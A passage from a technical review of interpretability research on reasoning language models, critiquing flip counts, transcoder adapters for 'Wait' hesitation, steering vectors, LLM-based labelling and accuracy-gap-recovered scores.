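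This would explain why the kind of patch made so little difference. It would also explain why, when at least one attention or MLP patch repaired a response, about 77% of all such patches repaired it, which suggests that success depended on the response and hardly at all on the patch. Precision failures could be easier to repair for the same reason. A slight rewording may remove a stray comma, but a response that is 50 words too short will probably remain too short.

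All the runs used greedy decoding, so the random seed should make no difference. Yet when Senthil Kumar repeated the comparison with two other seeds, the gap between the modes varied by up to 0.55 points, or three prompts. Rerunning each failing prompt without a patch would show how many succeed without one, but the paper reports no such control.

### Flipped answers need a baseline

Unpatched reruns matter whenever researchers count *flips*, answers that change between right and wrong after an intervention. If a model solves a problem with probability p, two independent rollouts of the unaltered model give different results with probability

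2p(1 − p)

Two runs of the same model disagree on a problem 32% of the time if the model solves it with probability p = 0.8, and 50% of the time if p = 0.5. In the invented benchmark of easy and hard problems, the average is 18%, so two runs would disagree on about five of the 30 problems. Park and colleagues compare the problems a model newly solves and newly misses after further training, and read the examples as signs of a changed reasoning style, but variation between runs would produce such examples even if training had changed nothing.

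A count of flips can also miss an effect. Suppose an ablation lowers the chance of solving a problem from 50% to zero. The original answer is right half the time and the new one is always wrong, so the flip rate is 50%, the same as without the ablation. Comparing success rates over several rollouts would show the drop.

Besides truncating traces, Li and colleagues counted flips in a test of whether a model's internal preference for an answer affects what it writes. They took the direction in the model's activations that raises the logit of the right answer, d, and subtracted the activation's component along it:

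h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Here h is the residual stream at the last token, d has length 1, and α is the strength. The model then wrote a new response of up to 256 tokens with greedy decoding. Across four models, three benchmarks and four depths, 0% to 55% of answers switched from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The highest rate, 11 of 20 problems, came from the 32B distilled R1 model on ProsQA, a test of planning a path through a graph.

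The study doesn't report how often answers flip when the unaltered model is resampled. The closest comparison is a separate check that drew three responses per problem at a temperature of 0.6. The 7B distilled model gave the same answer all three times on 93% of ProsQA problems, so two of its responses would disagree on at most 7%. Its flip rates under ablation were 25–38%. This is reasonable evidence that ablation had some effect on this model and task, although the 256-token limit could also have changed answers unless the unaltered responses had the same limit. The study has no such comparison for the other models in the ablation experiment.

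Even with resampling, the study would not show that the effect is specific to the answer's direction, because it has no control that makes an equally large change along a random direction. A strength of 1 removes the component, but the researchers also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. At 10, the formula reverses the component and makes it nine times as large. In one example at that strength, the model wrote only a repeated fragment of the answer word. A change of that size along a random direction might also break the text.

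Another difficulty is that greedy decoding can turn a tiny change in probabilities into a different answer. *Ghost Heads Across Training* reports that in OLMo-3-7B and two other model families, patching certain attention heads often restored the right answer under greedy decoding but had almost no effect on the output distribution. A researcher would include these heads in the circuit if they counted only changes in the greedy answer, but not if they compared the distributions.

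## A sparse replacement model that writes the whole trace

The ablations in the last section removed a few components and left the rest of the model intact. A more demanding approach is to build a simplified version of the model, let it write complete traces, and compare them with the original's. Hu, Ward and colleagues did this for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), then used the simplified version to find out what makes the model write "Wait".

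Hu and colleagues wanted to explain what training on 800,000 samples from R1 had changed in the MLP blocks of the ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### The ordinary model plus a correction

Their replacement model takes its attention heads from the reasoning model and its MLP blocks from the ordinary one. Next to each of the 28 MLP blocks they add a *transcoder adapter*, a small network T that learns to supply the difference:

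MLP_ordinary(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

The adapter first computes a list of activations a(x) from the block's input x, and then turns them into an output:

a(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec a(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the 8,192 entries in a(x) is a *feature*. Its row in W_enc determines which inputs activate it, and its column in W_dec determines what it adds to the residual stream. The 28 adapters have about 229,000 features in total, but few are active at once. Hu and colleagues trained five versions, which average 0.1 to 10 active features per layer at each token. Their main analysis uses the version that averages 1.4 per layer, or about 39 per token across the whole model. Transcoders that replace an entire MLP block typically need 20 to 200 per layer.

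The adapters can be this sparse because all of the ordinary model's computation stays in place unexplained, along with the changes that training made to the attention heads. The features therefore describe a difference between two models, whereas the circuit for the names task was meant to describe the whole mechanism.

### Training on finished text

The researchers trained the adapters on 50,000 traces, about 380 million tokens, written by Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. They minimized the sum of four kinds of penalty:

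- the KL divergence between the reasoning model's next-token predictions and the replacement model's;
- the squared distance between the two models' residual streams after each layer, relative to the stream's size;
- a *bridging loss*, which tests whether the two models' layers are interchangeable;
- a sparsity penalty on the features' activations.

To compute the bridging loss, they pick a layer at random, take one model's residual stream at that layer and pass it through the other model's remaining layers. They do this in both directions and penalize any divergence from the reasoning model's normal prediction. When they trained an adapter without this loss, the two models' residual streams still matched closely, but mixing their layers made predictions worse. A small numerical error can evidently matter a lot if later layers depend on the affected part. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*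 (2026) makes a similar distinction between *reconstruction*, how well a transcoder approximates one block's output, and *replacement*, how well the whole replacement model approximates the original.

All the penalties use fixed-trace scoring, so free generation tests something the training did not directly optimize.

### A lower and an upper reference

The lower reference is a *hybrid model*, which has the reasoning model's attention heads and the ordinary model's MLP blocks but no adapters. It corresponds to the empty circuit in the earlier formulas. If it already wrote long traces, the adapters would have little left to explain. Its responses averaged only 1,237 tokens, and it solved an average of 29.4% of the problems on AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Refitting its normalization parameters raised this to only 29.9%, and adding worked examples to the prompt roughly halved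 it. The changes in attention are therefore not enough for long reasoning, though they may be necessary. Testing whether they are necessary would require the opposite hybrid, with the ordinary model's attention heads and the reasoning model's MLP blocks.

For the upper reference, the researchers started from the hybrid and fine-tuned all its MLP weights to match the reasoning model's predictions. The resulting model is neither sparse nor interpretable. It serves as an estimate of how close a replacement can get to the original when trained on QwQ's traces, although the original was trained on R1's.

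### Token agreement and finished traces

*Top-1 error* is the share of positions where two models disagree on the most likely next token. Hu and colleagues measured it on 5 million tokens that the reasoning model had written. They also let most of the models write their own responses and recorded how often the text got stuck in repetition.

| Model | Top-1 error | Responses stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
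| Ordinary model | 39.2% | not reported |
| Hybrid | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Sparsest adapters (0.1 active features per layer) | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Densest adapters (10 active features per layer) | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuned MLP blocks | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning model | 0% | 0.2% |

The KL divergence followed the same pattern as the top-1 error. The researchers also replaced only the first few layers, the last few, or a single layer, and each partial replacement diverged less from the reasoning model than the full replacement did. If the adapters had merely learned to cancel each other's errors, using only some of them should have made the predictions worse.

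When the adapters generated freely, their traces ranged from about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to 13,000 on AIME 2025, close to the lengths of the reasoning model's own traces. The adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. The fine-tuned MLP blocks fell short by a similar amount, so Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the training data.

Even with the densest adapters, the replacement model's most likely token differs from the original model's about once every 11 tokens, or more than 700 times in an 8,000-token trace. By the chain rule, the two models' distributions over whole texts must be far apart. The replacement model can still reason, presumably because most differences are between acceptable alternatives, such as "so" and "thus".

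High agreement doesn't guarantee reasoning either. Many tokens are easy to predict from the text before them, so the hybrid agrees with the reasoning model at 71.5% of positions even though it writes short answers and solves few problems. The sparsest adapters agree at 86.4% and write long traces. These two percentages alone aren't enough to predict that only one of the models would reason at length.

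The last column of the table shows how often the model got stuck in a loop. Fixed-trace scoring misses this failure because the reasoning model's own text contains almost no such loops. The sparsest adapters' top-1 error is only 4.4 points higher than the densest adapters', but they got stuck nearly four times as often. On AIME 2025, the version used for the main analysis got stuck in 17.7% of responses, while the reasoning model never did.

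This failure also affects the comparison of trace lengths. Hu and colleagues cut a response wherever one short phrase filled more than a quarter of a 200-token window, and counted only the text before the cut. Without this rule, a looping response might have run to the 32,768-token limit. If the looping AIME responses were 13,000 tokens long when cut and would otherwise have reached the limit, the average length would have been about 3,500 tokens higher without the rule. *The Halt Vector* (2026) warns that truncation distorts both length and accuracy, so it uses the same token limit in every condition.

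### From one "Wait" to two groups of features

Hu and colleagues began their study of hesitation with a single token. On one AIME problem, the replacement model had generated about 1,100 tokens of reasoning and correctly identified the two required numbers as 21 and 49, with a sum of 70. Its most likely next token was "Wait". They drew an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each earlier token and each active feature contributed to this prediction, including contributions that pass through the ordinary model's MLP blocks.

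The largest contributions came from *hesitation output features*, which directly raise the logits of words like "Wait". The only notable adapter features that fed into these were *template features*, which are active only on the formatting tokens around the prompt. The rest of the input came from the ordinary model's processing of the text. Earlier occurrences of "Wait" also contributed, as they would if the model were continuing a pattern.

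The proposed answer, 70, contributed very little, and the graph had no features for checking the answer or expressing doubt. Graphs for other hesitations looked similar, including one for a hesitation apparently caused by a typo in the prompt. The researchers concluded that the two groups of features were broadly responsible for hesitation.

But this graph doesn't break down the ordinary model's computation. If the ordinary model already estimates whether an answer is reliable, a hesitation feature could depend on that estimate, and the graph would show only a connection from the text to the feature.

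Larger models show some evidence of such an estimate. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, including a distilled R1. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, then found a direction for confidence by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. Adding this direction at the end of a proposed answer lowered the probability that a word such as "Wait" or "But" came next by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. Hesitation may work differently in the smaller model, but the lack of checking features in its graph is only weak evidence that it doesn't check.

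*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also found features that influence both the word "wait" and the reasoning after it in a distilled R1 model based on Llama. It did not identify a circuit connecting these features across layers, leaving that to future work.

### Removing and adding 5,623 features

To test their explanation on whole responses, Hu and colleagues searched all the adapters for hesitation output features and template features. They found 4,812 hesitation output features, each of which had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens it promoted most. They counted another 811 as template features because at least 80% of their strongest activations occurred at the same position in the prompt's formatting. The two groups make up about 2.4% of all adapter features.

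They tested necessity by removing these features from the full adapters, and sufficiency by adding only these features to the hybrid. They measured how many times the model wrote "wait" per 1,000 tokens.

| Starting model | Change | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full adapters | None | 5.5 |
| Full adapters | Output features removed | 1.5 |
| Full adapters | Both groups removed | 0.5 |
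| Hybrid | None | near 0 |
| Hybrid | Template features added | 0.2 |
| Hybrid | Output features added | 1.5 |
| Hybrid | Both groups added | 8.2 |

With both groups removed, the average response shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. As a control, the researchers removed or added random features. Even 50,000 random features, nearly nine times the number of selected ones, had a smaller effect.

If we take the hybrid's rate as zero, the normalized faithfulness of the selected features is 8.2 / 5.5, or 149%. A score above 100% suggests that other features suppress the word, much as the negative name movers suppressed the correct name. Hu and colleagues found that adding about 5,000 more features, which are active just before hesitation words, returned the rate to the full adapters' level without changing the length. They suspect that these features vary the wording. The selected features are therefore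 enough to produce hesitation, but not at the same rate as the full adapters.

The two groups also interact, producing rates of 0.2 and 1.5 separately but 8.2 together. A researcher who added the template features alone would have concluded that they do almost nothing, a mistake that Wang and colleagues' minimality test is designed to avoid. The 5,623 features are unlikely to be a minimal set, because "but" is common in ordinary prose and some of the features that promote it may have nothing to do with hesitation.

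The necessity result is partly circular because the researchers chose output features that promote certain words and then counted one of those words. They acknowledge that the drop in the count is perhaps unsurprising. Banning "wait" from the output would reduce the count to zero without explaining anything about the mechanism.

The template features are better evidence because the researchers selected them by position, regardless of which words they promote. Adding them to the output features still raised the rate from 1.5 to 8.2. Trace length wasn't a selection criterion either, though a model that doesn't write "Wait" after an answer is more likely to stop there.

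The random features don't address the circularity, because most of them have no particular connection to the word "wait". A stricter control would remove features that promote other common words, such as "so" or "then", and are active equally often. If that also halved the response length, the effect on length would not be specific to hesitation.

### Shorter traces with mostly the same answers

Removing both groups more than halved response lengths on the four benchmarks. On AMC 2023, the average fell from 7,200 tokens to 3,200. Accuracy stayed the same on AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025.

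The same features can therefore be necessary for one measure but not for another. Someone who scored these features only by final answers would have dismissed them on three of the four benchmarks, even though they account for more than half of the text.

The AIME comparison uses ten responses to each of 30 problems, so the 6-point drop in accuracy is 18 responses out of 300. Variation between rollouts gives the difference a standard error of up to 3.4 points, so a real loss on these problems is likely but not certain. The other benchmarks had 400 to 594 responses per condition. Their differences could have a standard error of around 3 points, so a small loss might have gone unnoticed.

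Data from Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues suggest why the answers change so little. In about 87% of their models' responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet stated an answer about eight times on average. Most of the rechecking confirmed the answer the model already had. In the other 13%, the model proposed at least two different answers, and in those cases a model that hesitates less might stop at the wrong one.

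Other ways of shortening traces also reduce accuracy more on hard problems. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues shortened traces by 8–20% on average by adding a small amount of their confidence direction throughout generation, but one model, Olmo 3 32B, fell from 80.8% to 75.8% accuracy on AIME 2026. Adding the direction only after 5,000 tokens kept its accuracy at 79.2% but shortened traces less. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to reason more briefly. When given enough tokens to finish, this version scored within one point of the original on most test sets, but it solved 15 fewer problems in competition mathematics and 25 fewer on a particularly hard set.

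### From the replacement model to the original

The feature removals show how the replacement model works. To make a claim about the reasoning model, the researchers also had to intervene on that model, but its MLP weights have no separate features to delete. Deleting a feature is equivalent to adding a copy with the opposite output, since the two cancel, so the researchers added such copies of the selected features to the reasoning model.

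At full strength, the reversed copies made the text incoherent. Hu and colleagues suspect the features receive somewhat different inputs in the reasoning model. At half strength, responses became shorter and accuracy fell slightly, though more than it had in the replacement model.

This is reasonable evidence that the features correspond to something in the original model, but it is weaker than the result in the replacement model, where the cancellation is exact. The researchers chose the strength after seeing the full version fail, and they describe random-feature controls only for the replacement model.

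### What a count of "wait" measures

Counting how often a model writes "wait" is easy to reproduce and needs no judgement, but the word is not the same thing as hesitation. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a model that hardly used it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points in these cases, even though 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

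Hesitation can also appear in other words. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but often starts sentences with "but" or "perhaps". Hu and colleagues selected features for four hesitation words but report the rate of only one, so a shift to different wording would look like less hesitation. However, responses also got shorter, which makes a mere change of wording unlikely here.

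The rate also depends on sampling temperature. One model that Kou and colleagues tested wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. The 7B distilled R1 model itself wrote it 3.4 to 6.0 times per 1,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. The full adapters' rate of 5.5 is within this range, although the two studies used different problem sets.

Whether the word responds to mistakes is a separate question. To test this, Kou and colleagues gave models the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The *hit rate* is how often it followed an error, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it followed correct steps. A standard measure of how well the word separates the two cases is

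d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the word is unrelated to errors. For the base version of OLMo-3 7B, the rates were 47.1% and 19.9%, which gives a d′ of 0.77. After reinforcement learning they were 73.7% and 25.4%, and d′ rose to 1.29. The model had become better at reacting to errors but also hesitated more often when nothing was wrong.

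This test would usefully extend the study of the hesitation features. If removing them lowered both rates but left d′ the same, they would control how readily the model hesitates, and another mechanism would detect the errors. If d′ fell to zero, the features would be necessary for responding to errors at all. The single graph, in which the model hesitated after a correct answer, can't distinguish these possibilities.

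A researcher can also measure backtracking without counting words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their activations instead of in text. It counts backtracking when a model's leading answer stays the same for at least three steps, then changes to another that leads for at least three steps and becomes the final answer. For written traces, Scalena and colleagues' method of forcing an answer after every sentence could provide the same information but would take far more compute than counting words.

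Even two measures of the same decision can disagree. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues compared two ways to make a model stop after a proposed answer: adding the confidence direction and adding a confident sentence to the text. In the distilled model, the direction reduced the probability of a backtracking word much more, but the sentence more often made the model finish its reasoning within the next 128 tokens. Scoring only the next token would therefore have ranked the two interventions in the wrong order for studying when the trace ends.

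### Behaviours labelled by another model

Some behaviours have no fixed vocabulary, so researchers often ask a language model to label them. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to divide traces into labelled passages. The six labels included "backtracking", defined in the instructions as deciding to change approach, and "uncertainty-estimation", for passages where the reasoning model states its own uncertainty.

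The researchers collected traces for 500 tasks from three distilled R1 models. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations in and just before passages with that label and subtracted the average over all traces. The result is a *steering vector*, which they could add to the model's activations to encourage the behaviour or subtract to discourage it. They chose the layer by estimating how much the vector changed the next-token distribution. This estimate doesn't show whether the vector has the intended effect, since a vector that produced nonsense would also score highly.

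They then steered the models on 50 new tasks and labelled the responses. Adding the vectors for backtracking and uncertainty increased the share of tokens with those labels, and subtracting them reduced it. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they don't report how steering affected accuracy, and they don't report a random control. They also limited responses to 1,000 tokens, so the study can't show what steering does to a long trace.

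GPT-4o's labels determined both which passages went into the vectors and how well the vectors scored, so any systematic mistake would affect both. If it tended to label every sentence containing "Wait" as backtracking, the vector would partly represent that word, and steering with it would seem to control backtracking even if the model never changed its approach. In the paper's example, a riddle about a map, one sentence begins "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" and goes on to the idea that leads to the answer. GPT-4o labels this sentence as backtracking, but it could equally be a refinement. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours or found ones that weren't there, and suggest using several models or human validation.

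The usual validation is to have people label a sample of the same sentences. *Precision* is the share of the model's detections that people confirm, and *recall* is the share of people's detections that the model also found. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose people and the model each label 20 out of 100 sentences as backtracking, with 15 sentences in common. They agree on 90 sentences. They would agree on about 68 by chance, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues report a precision of 0.89 for the system that located their proposed answers. That is high, but precision doesn't measure how many answers the system missed.

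A language model can agree well with experts on individual sentences and still get a trend backwards. Kou and colleagues compared two language models with a panel of experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3, taken before and after reinforcement learning. The experts found that the share of sentences revising earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. The first model had a kappa of 0.64 but reported a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it found far too many revisions in the text from before reinforcement learning. The second had only a slightly higher kappa, 0.71, but reported a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%.

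An intervention can cause the same problem by changing how easy a behaviour is to recognize. Suppose a trace changes approach ten times and announces five of these changes with "Wait". The labelling model finds all five announced changes and 40% of the others, seven in total. Steering removes the word but keeps all ten changes, and the labelling model now finds only four. Backtracking appears to have fallen by 43%, although the reasoning is the same. To detect this, people would have to label text from both the steered and the unsteered model without knowing which was which.

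## Steering a base model and measuring the accuracy gap recovered

The steering experiments in the last section used GPT-4o to measure how often a behaviour appeared in the text. A harder test is whether steering helps a model solve problems. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to nine pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and its *base model*, the model as it was before reasoning training. The paper's method, *constructive model diffing*, builds the difference between the two models out of interpretable parts, adds these parts to the base model, and measures how much of the reasoning model's extra accuracy this recovers.

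### Building the hybrid

The researchers first sorted sentences from reasoning traces into types. They collected traces for 12,102 exam questions and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a learned list. The lists they selected have 5 to 15 entries, and each sentence can use at most three, so every entry has to stand for a broad category of sentence. A language model named the categories from examples, giving names such as "Problem Decomposition", "Performing Calculations" and "Answer Declarations".

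Each category then needed a steering vector. The researchers fed the reasoning model's traces on 9,794 other questions to the base model and found the tokens that the base model's top prediction missed. The autoencoder assigned each of these positions to a category. Training adjusted the vectors until adding them made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. If h is the base model's residual stream about 37% of the way through its layers, and c is the category, steering changes it to

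h′ = h + α(h, c) v_c

where v_c is the category's vector and α is a strength set by a small network trained alongside the vectors.

During generation, the reasoning model runs next to the base model and decides when to steer. Each token takes up to four steps:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If their top predictions agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and picks the most active category.
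4. The base model predicts again with that category's vector added, and the hybrid writes the new prediction.

In an invented example, the base model would start its solution with "The" and the reasoning model with "To". The autoencoder selects "Problem Decomposition", and the steered base model, which is never given the reasoning model's word, might then write "To", or perhaps "First".

### Results for nine pairs

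The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (A_hybrid − A_base) / (A_reasoning − A_base)

The fraction of the accuracy gap recovered is the normalized faithfulness formula with accuracy instead of logit difference, and the base model instead of the empty circuit. On GSM8K, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of the problems, its reasoning version solved 97.2%, and the hybrid (the steered base model) solved 95.5%. The hybrid therefore recovered 26.0 of the 27.7 points, or about 94%.

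That reasoning version comes from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that trained four Qwen2.5 base models by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model when its own attempts succeed. Four other pairs use distilled R1 models. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The table gives the gap recovered on GSM8K, MATH500 and 1,000 more problems from the same source as MATH500.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Further MATH problems | Tokens steered |
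|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5–7% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 5–9% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 6–7% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 13–15% |
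| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

Venhoff and colleagues report that steering recovers about 76% of the accuracy gap for the RL-trained models and 11% for the distilled ones. The 76% is the average over all three test sets, but the 11% matches only the average over GSM8K and MATH500. Over all three, the distilled average is about 8%. Dividing the total points gained by the total gap gives a similar contrast, 73% and 7%.

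The averages don't show that recovery tends to fall with model size among the RL-trained models. On the two sets of MATH problems, recovery is at least 95% for the smallest model but only 49–60% for the two largest. ORZ-32B's hybrid is still 14 points short of the reasoning model on MATH500.

All the models had a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, so the hybrid hasn't been tested on very long traces. The limit is about half the average length that Hu and colleagues found for a 7B distilled R1 model on MATH-500, so it is surprising that the distilled models here solved at least 93% of those problems within it.

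### What changed after the first version

The first version of the paper appeared in October 2025. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, quotes its GSM8K results for the smallest distilled pair, and they differ a good deal from the final ones:

| Version | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 83.8% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
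| 2026 | 74.0% | 73.5% | 90.8% | −3.0% |

The base model's score fell by about 10 points and the reasoning model's rose by 10, although both versions name the same two models. The change must come from the evaluation, and could be due to the prompts, sampling, token limit or grading. The formula also gives a misleading result for the 2025 figures. The hybrid and the reasoning model both scored 3.0 points below the base model, so dividing one difference by the other gives a recovery of 100%, even though steering lowered the score.

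The construction of the hybrid also changed. According to Nasvytis, the first version trained a general vector for the style of the reasoning model's text and screened several candidate continuations by the probability the reasoning model assigned them. In the 2026 version, the hybrid outputs the steered base model's top prediction, so the reasoning model has less control over the wording.

The grouping of the models also changed. An earlier conference abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* refers to five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, so QwQ-32B was presumably the fifth RL-trained model. A separate category describes QwQ's training more accurately, but it also improves the headline figure, since the RL average in the final results would be 65% with QwQ included.

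Nasvytis also ran the first version's code on ten problems, which is too few to test the method. The run does show how much grading can matter, because an automatic parser marked several correct hybrid answers wrong because of their formatting. The final paper uses a language model as the grader, and its grades agreed well with a human's (kappa 0.88).

### Gap recovered as a faithfulness score

The accuracy gap recovered tests only sufficiency. A high score shows that the base model can reach the right answers with the vectors' help, but not that the reasoning model uses the same mechanisms. Researchers could test necessity by removing the category directions from the reasoning model and checking whether its accuracy falls towards the base model's. Hu and colleagues did something similar when they carried their hesitation features over to the original model.

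The hybrid also gets full credit for a correct answer when its reasoning is incomplete or differs from the reasoning model's. In the paper's example, the problem is to find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for all x between 0 and 1. The base model gets it wrong. The hybrid proposes 1, decides this is too low, then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and correctly answers 17. But it checks the condition at only three values of x and never shows that a larger total is impossible. The hybrid's score would be the same whether the reasoning model, ORZ-32B, proves the bound or also guesses.

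Because the formula divides by the gap, small gaps make it unstable. If each of the three accuracies has an independent standard error s, the gap is G and the recovery is r, then the standard error of r is roughly

(s / G) × √(1 + r² + (1 − r)²)

If s = 2 points, which is typical for 500 problems, a hybrid that recovers 30 points of a 40-point gap has a gap recovery of 75%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A hybrid that recovers 4 points of a 5-point gap has a gap recovery of 80%, but with a standard error of about 52 percentage points. The second result is compatible with no recovery, and even the sign of the 5-point gap is somewhat uncertain.

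The 107% gap recovery for ORZ-0.5B has a standard error of about 23 percentage points because the gap itself is only 9.7 points. Testing all three models on the same problems should reduce this error somewhat. The paper reports a margin of at most 0.3 points for each base and hybrid accuracy, but that covers only the grader's variation on a single greedy response per problem.

The base model's score, which sets the lower end of the gap, also depends partly on the choice of prompt. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model and the hybrid a bare question-and-answer prompt, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. They told the reasoning models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. A better prompt might therefore close some of the gap. If it raised Qwen2.5-32B from 69.5% to 90% on GSM8K without changing the hybrid's or the reasoning model's score, the hybrid's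 gain over the base model would be 5.5 points instead of 26.0.

Training the vectors gave different results from run to run, so the researchers trained three sets for each pair and kept the one that recovered the most of the gap on 788 questions outside the three test sets. Because the test questions weren't used to choose the set, the choice doesn't directly inflate the reported scores. But the scores describe the best of three attempts, and a typical attempt may do worse.

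### How much the reasoning model contributes

The hybrid can't run without the reasoning model, which processes every token the hybrid generates and flags each disagreement. A test of circuit faithfulness would ablate parts of the reasoning model, but here the whole model runs and only its output is restricted, to a yes or no and a category. The hybrid also has less chance to drift than a circuit generating text on its own, because the reasoning model checks it at every token.

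If the hybrid copied the reasoning model's token at every disagreement, it would reproduce that model's greedy text exactly and recover practically the whole gap without any steering vectors. If it detected the disagreements but left the base model unsteered, it would recover nothing, because its output would be the base model's. So no fixed share of the recovery can be attributed to comparing the models, but we can ask how much information the hybrid needs at each disagreement.

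Four controls help to answer this. The researchers ran them on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, where the complete method recovers about 77% of the gap on average over GSM8K and MATH500:

- With a randomly chosen category at each disagreement, recovery fell to 20–28%.
- With random directions of the same length in place of the trained vectors, it fell to −28% and −13%.
- With random directions and random categories together, it was −8% and −1%.
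- With steering at random positions instead of disagreements, it was −8% for the 1.5B model and 28% for the 32B model.

The random-direction control shows that steering in an arbitrary direction at the right moment does not help. The random-category control shows that roughly 50 of the 77 points depend on the reasoning model's choice of category. The random-position control is harder to interpret because it both leaves disagreements uncorrected and disturbs tokens on which the models agreed. None of the four controls tests whether the hybrid could work without the reasoning model. To test that, the researchers could train a small classifier on the base model's activations to predict when to steer and with which category, then switch the reasoning model off.

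Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied to so few tokens, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers by manipulating individual tokens. I don't think the numbers support this. If 12% of the tokens in a 500-token solution are steered, choosing among ten categories at each of those 60 tokens can convey up to 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs about 10. Nothing suggests that the vectors actually supply the answers, but the small share of steered tokens doesn't rule it out. The steered tokens are also exactly the ones where the base model was about to depart from the reasoning model's text.

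### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms that its base model already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. They attribute this difference to the training data: RL trains a model on its own attempts and so builds on what it can already do, while a distilled model has to imitate a teacher whose methods may be new to it. Larger base models would already have more of those methods, which would explain why recovery grows with size among the distilled models.

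The best evidence is at 32 billion parameters, where three reasoning models share the same base model and all solve 96–98% of MATH500. The hybrid solves 81.8% with vectors trained for ORZ-32B, but only about 66% with vectors trained for the distilled model or QwQ. The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is much weaker because the base models differ and the distilled model solves 93.4% of MATH500, while ORZ-1.5B solves 58.6%. The paper's statement that the two kinds of model perform similarly at similar sizes therefore does not hold at this size.

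The paper also cites the vectors' training results, in which the vectors predicted the reasoning model's tokens much better for the RL-trained models. It calls this an independent finding, but it is hardly independent of the hybrid's performance, because vectors that can't make the base model write the reasoning model's tokens will produce a poor hybrid.

Writing style could explain both results. A distilled model has learned to write like its teacher, so its predictions differ from its base model's more often, and many of the differences may be in phrasing. The few categories may be too coarse to correct these differences. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH500, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", account for 99% of the steered tokens, so a single vector is used for thousands of different corrections. For ORZ-7B, the three most common categories account for only 69%.

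*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* acknowledges that low recovery for distilled models could reflect the limits of the vectors. Its lay summary is less careful and says the low recovery means distillation taught "genuinely new skills". Hu and colleagues' adapters recovered much more of the added accuracy in a distilled model, but the adapters had far more features and the reasoning model's own attention heads, so this result fits either explanation.

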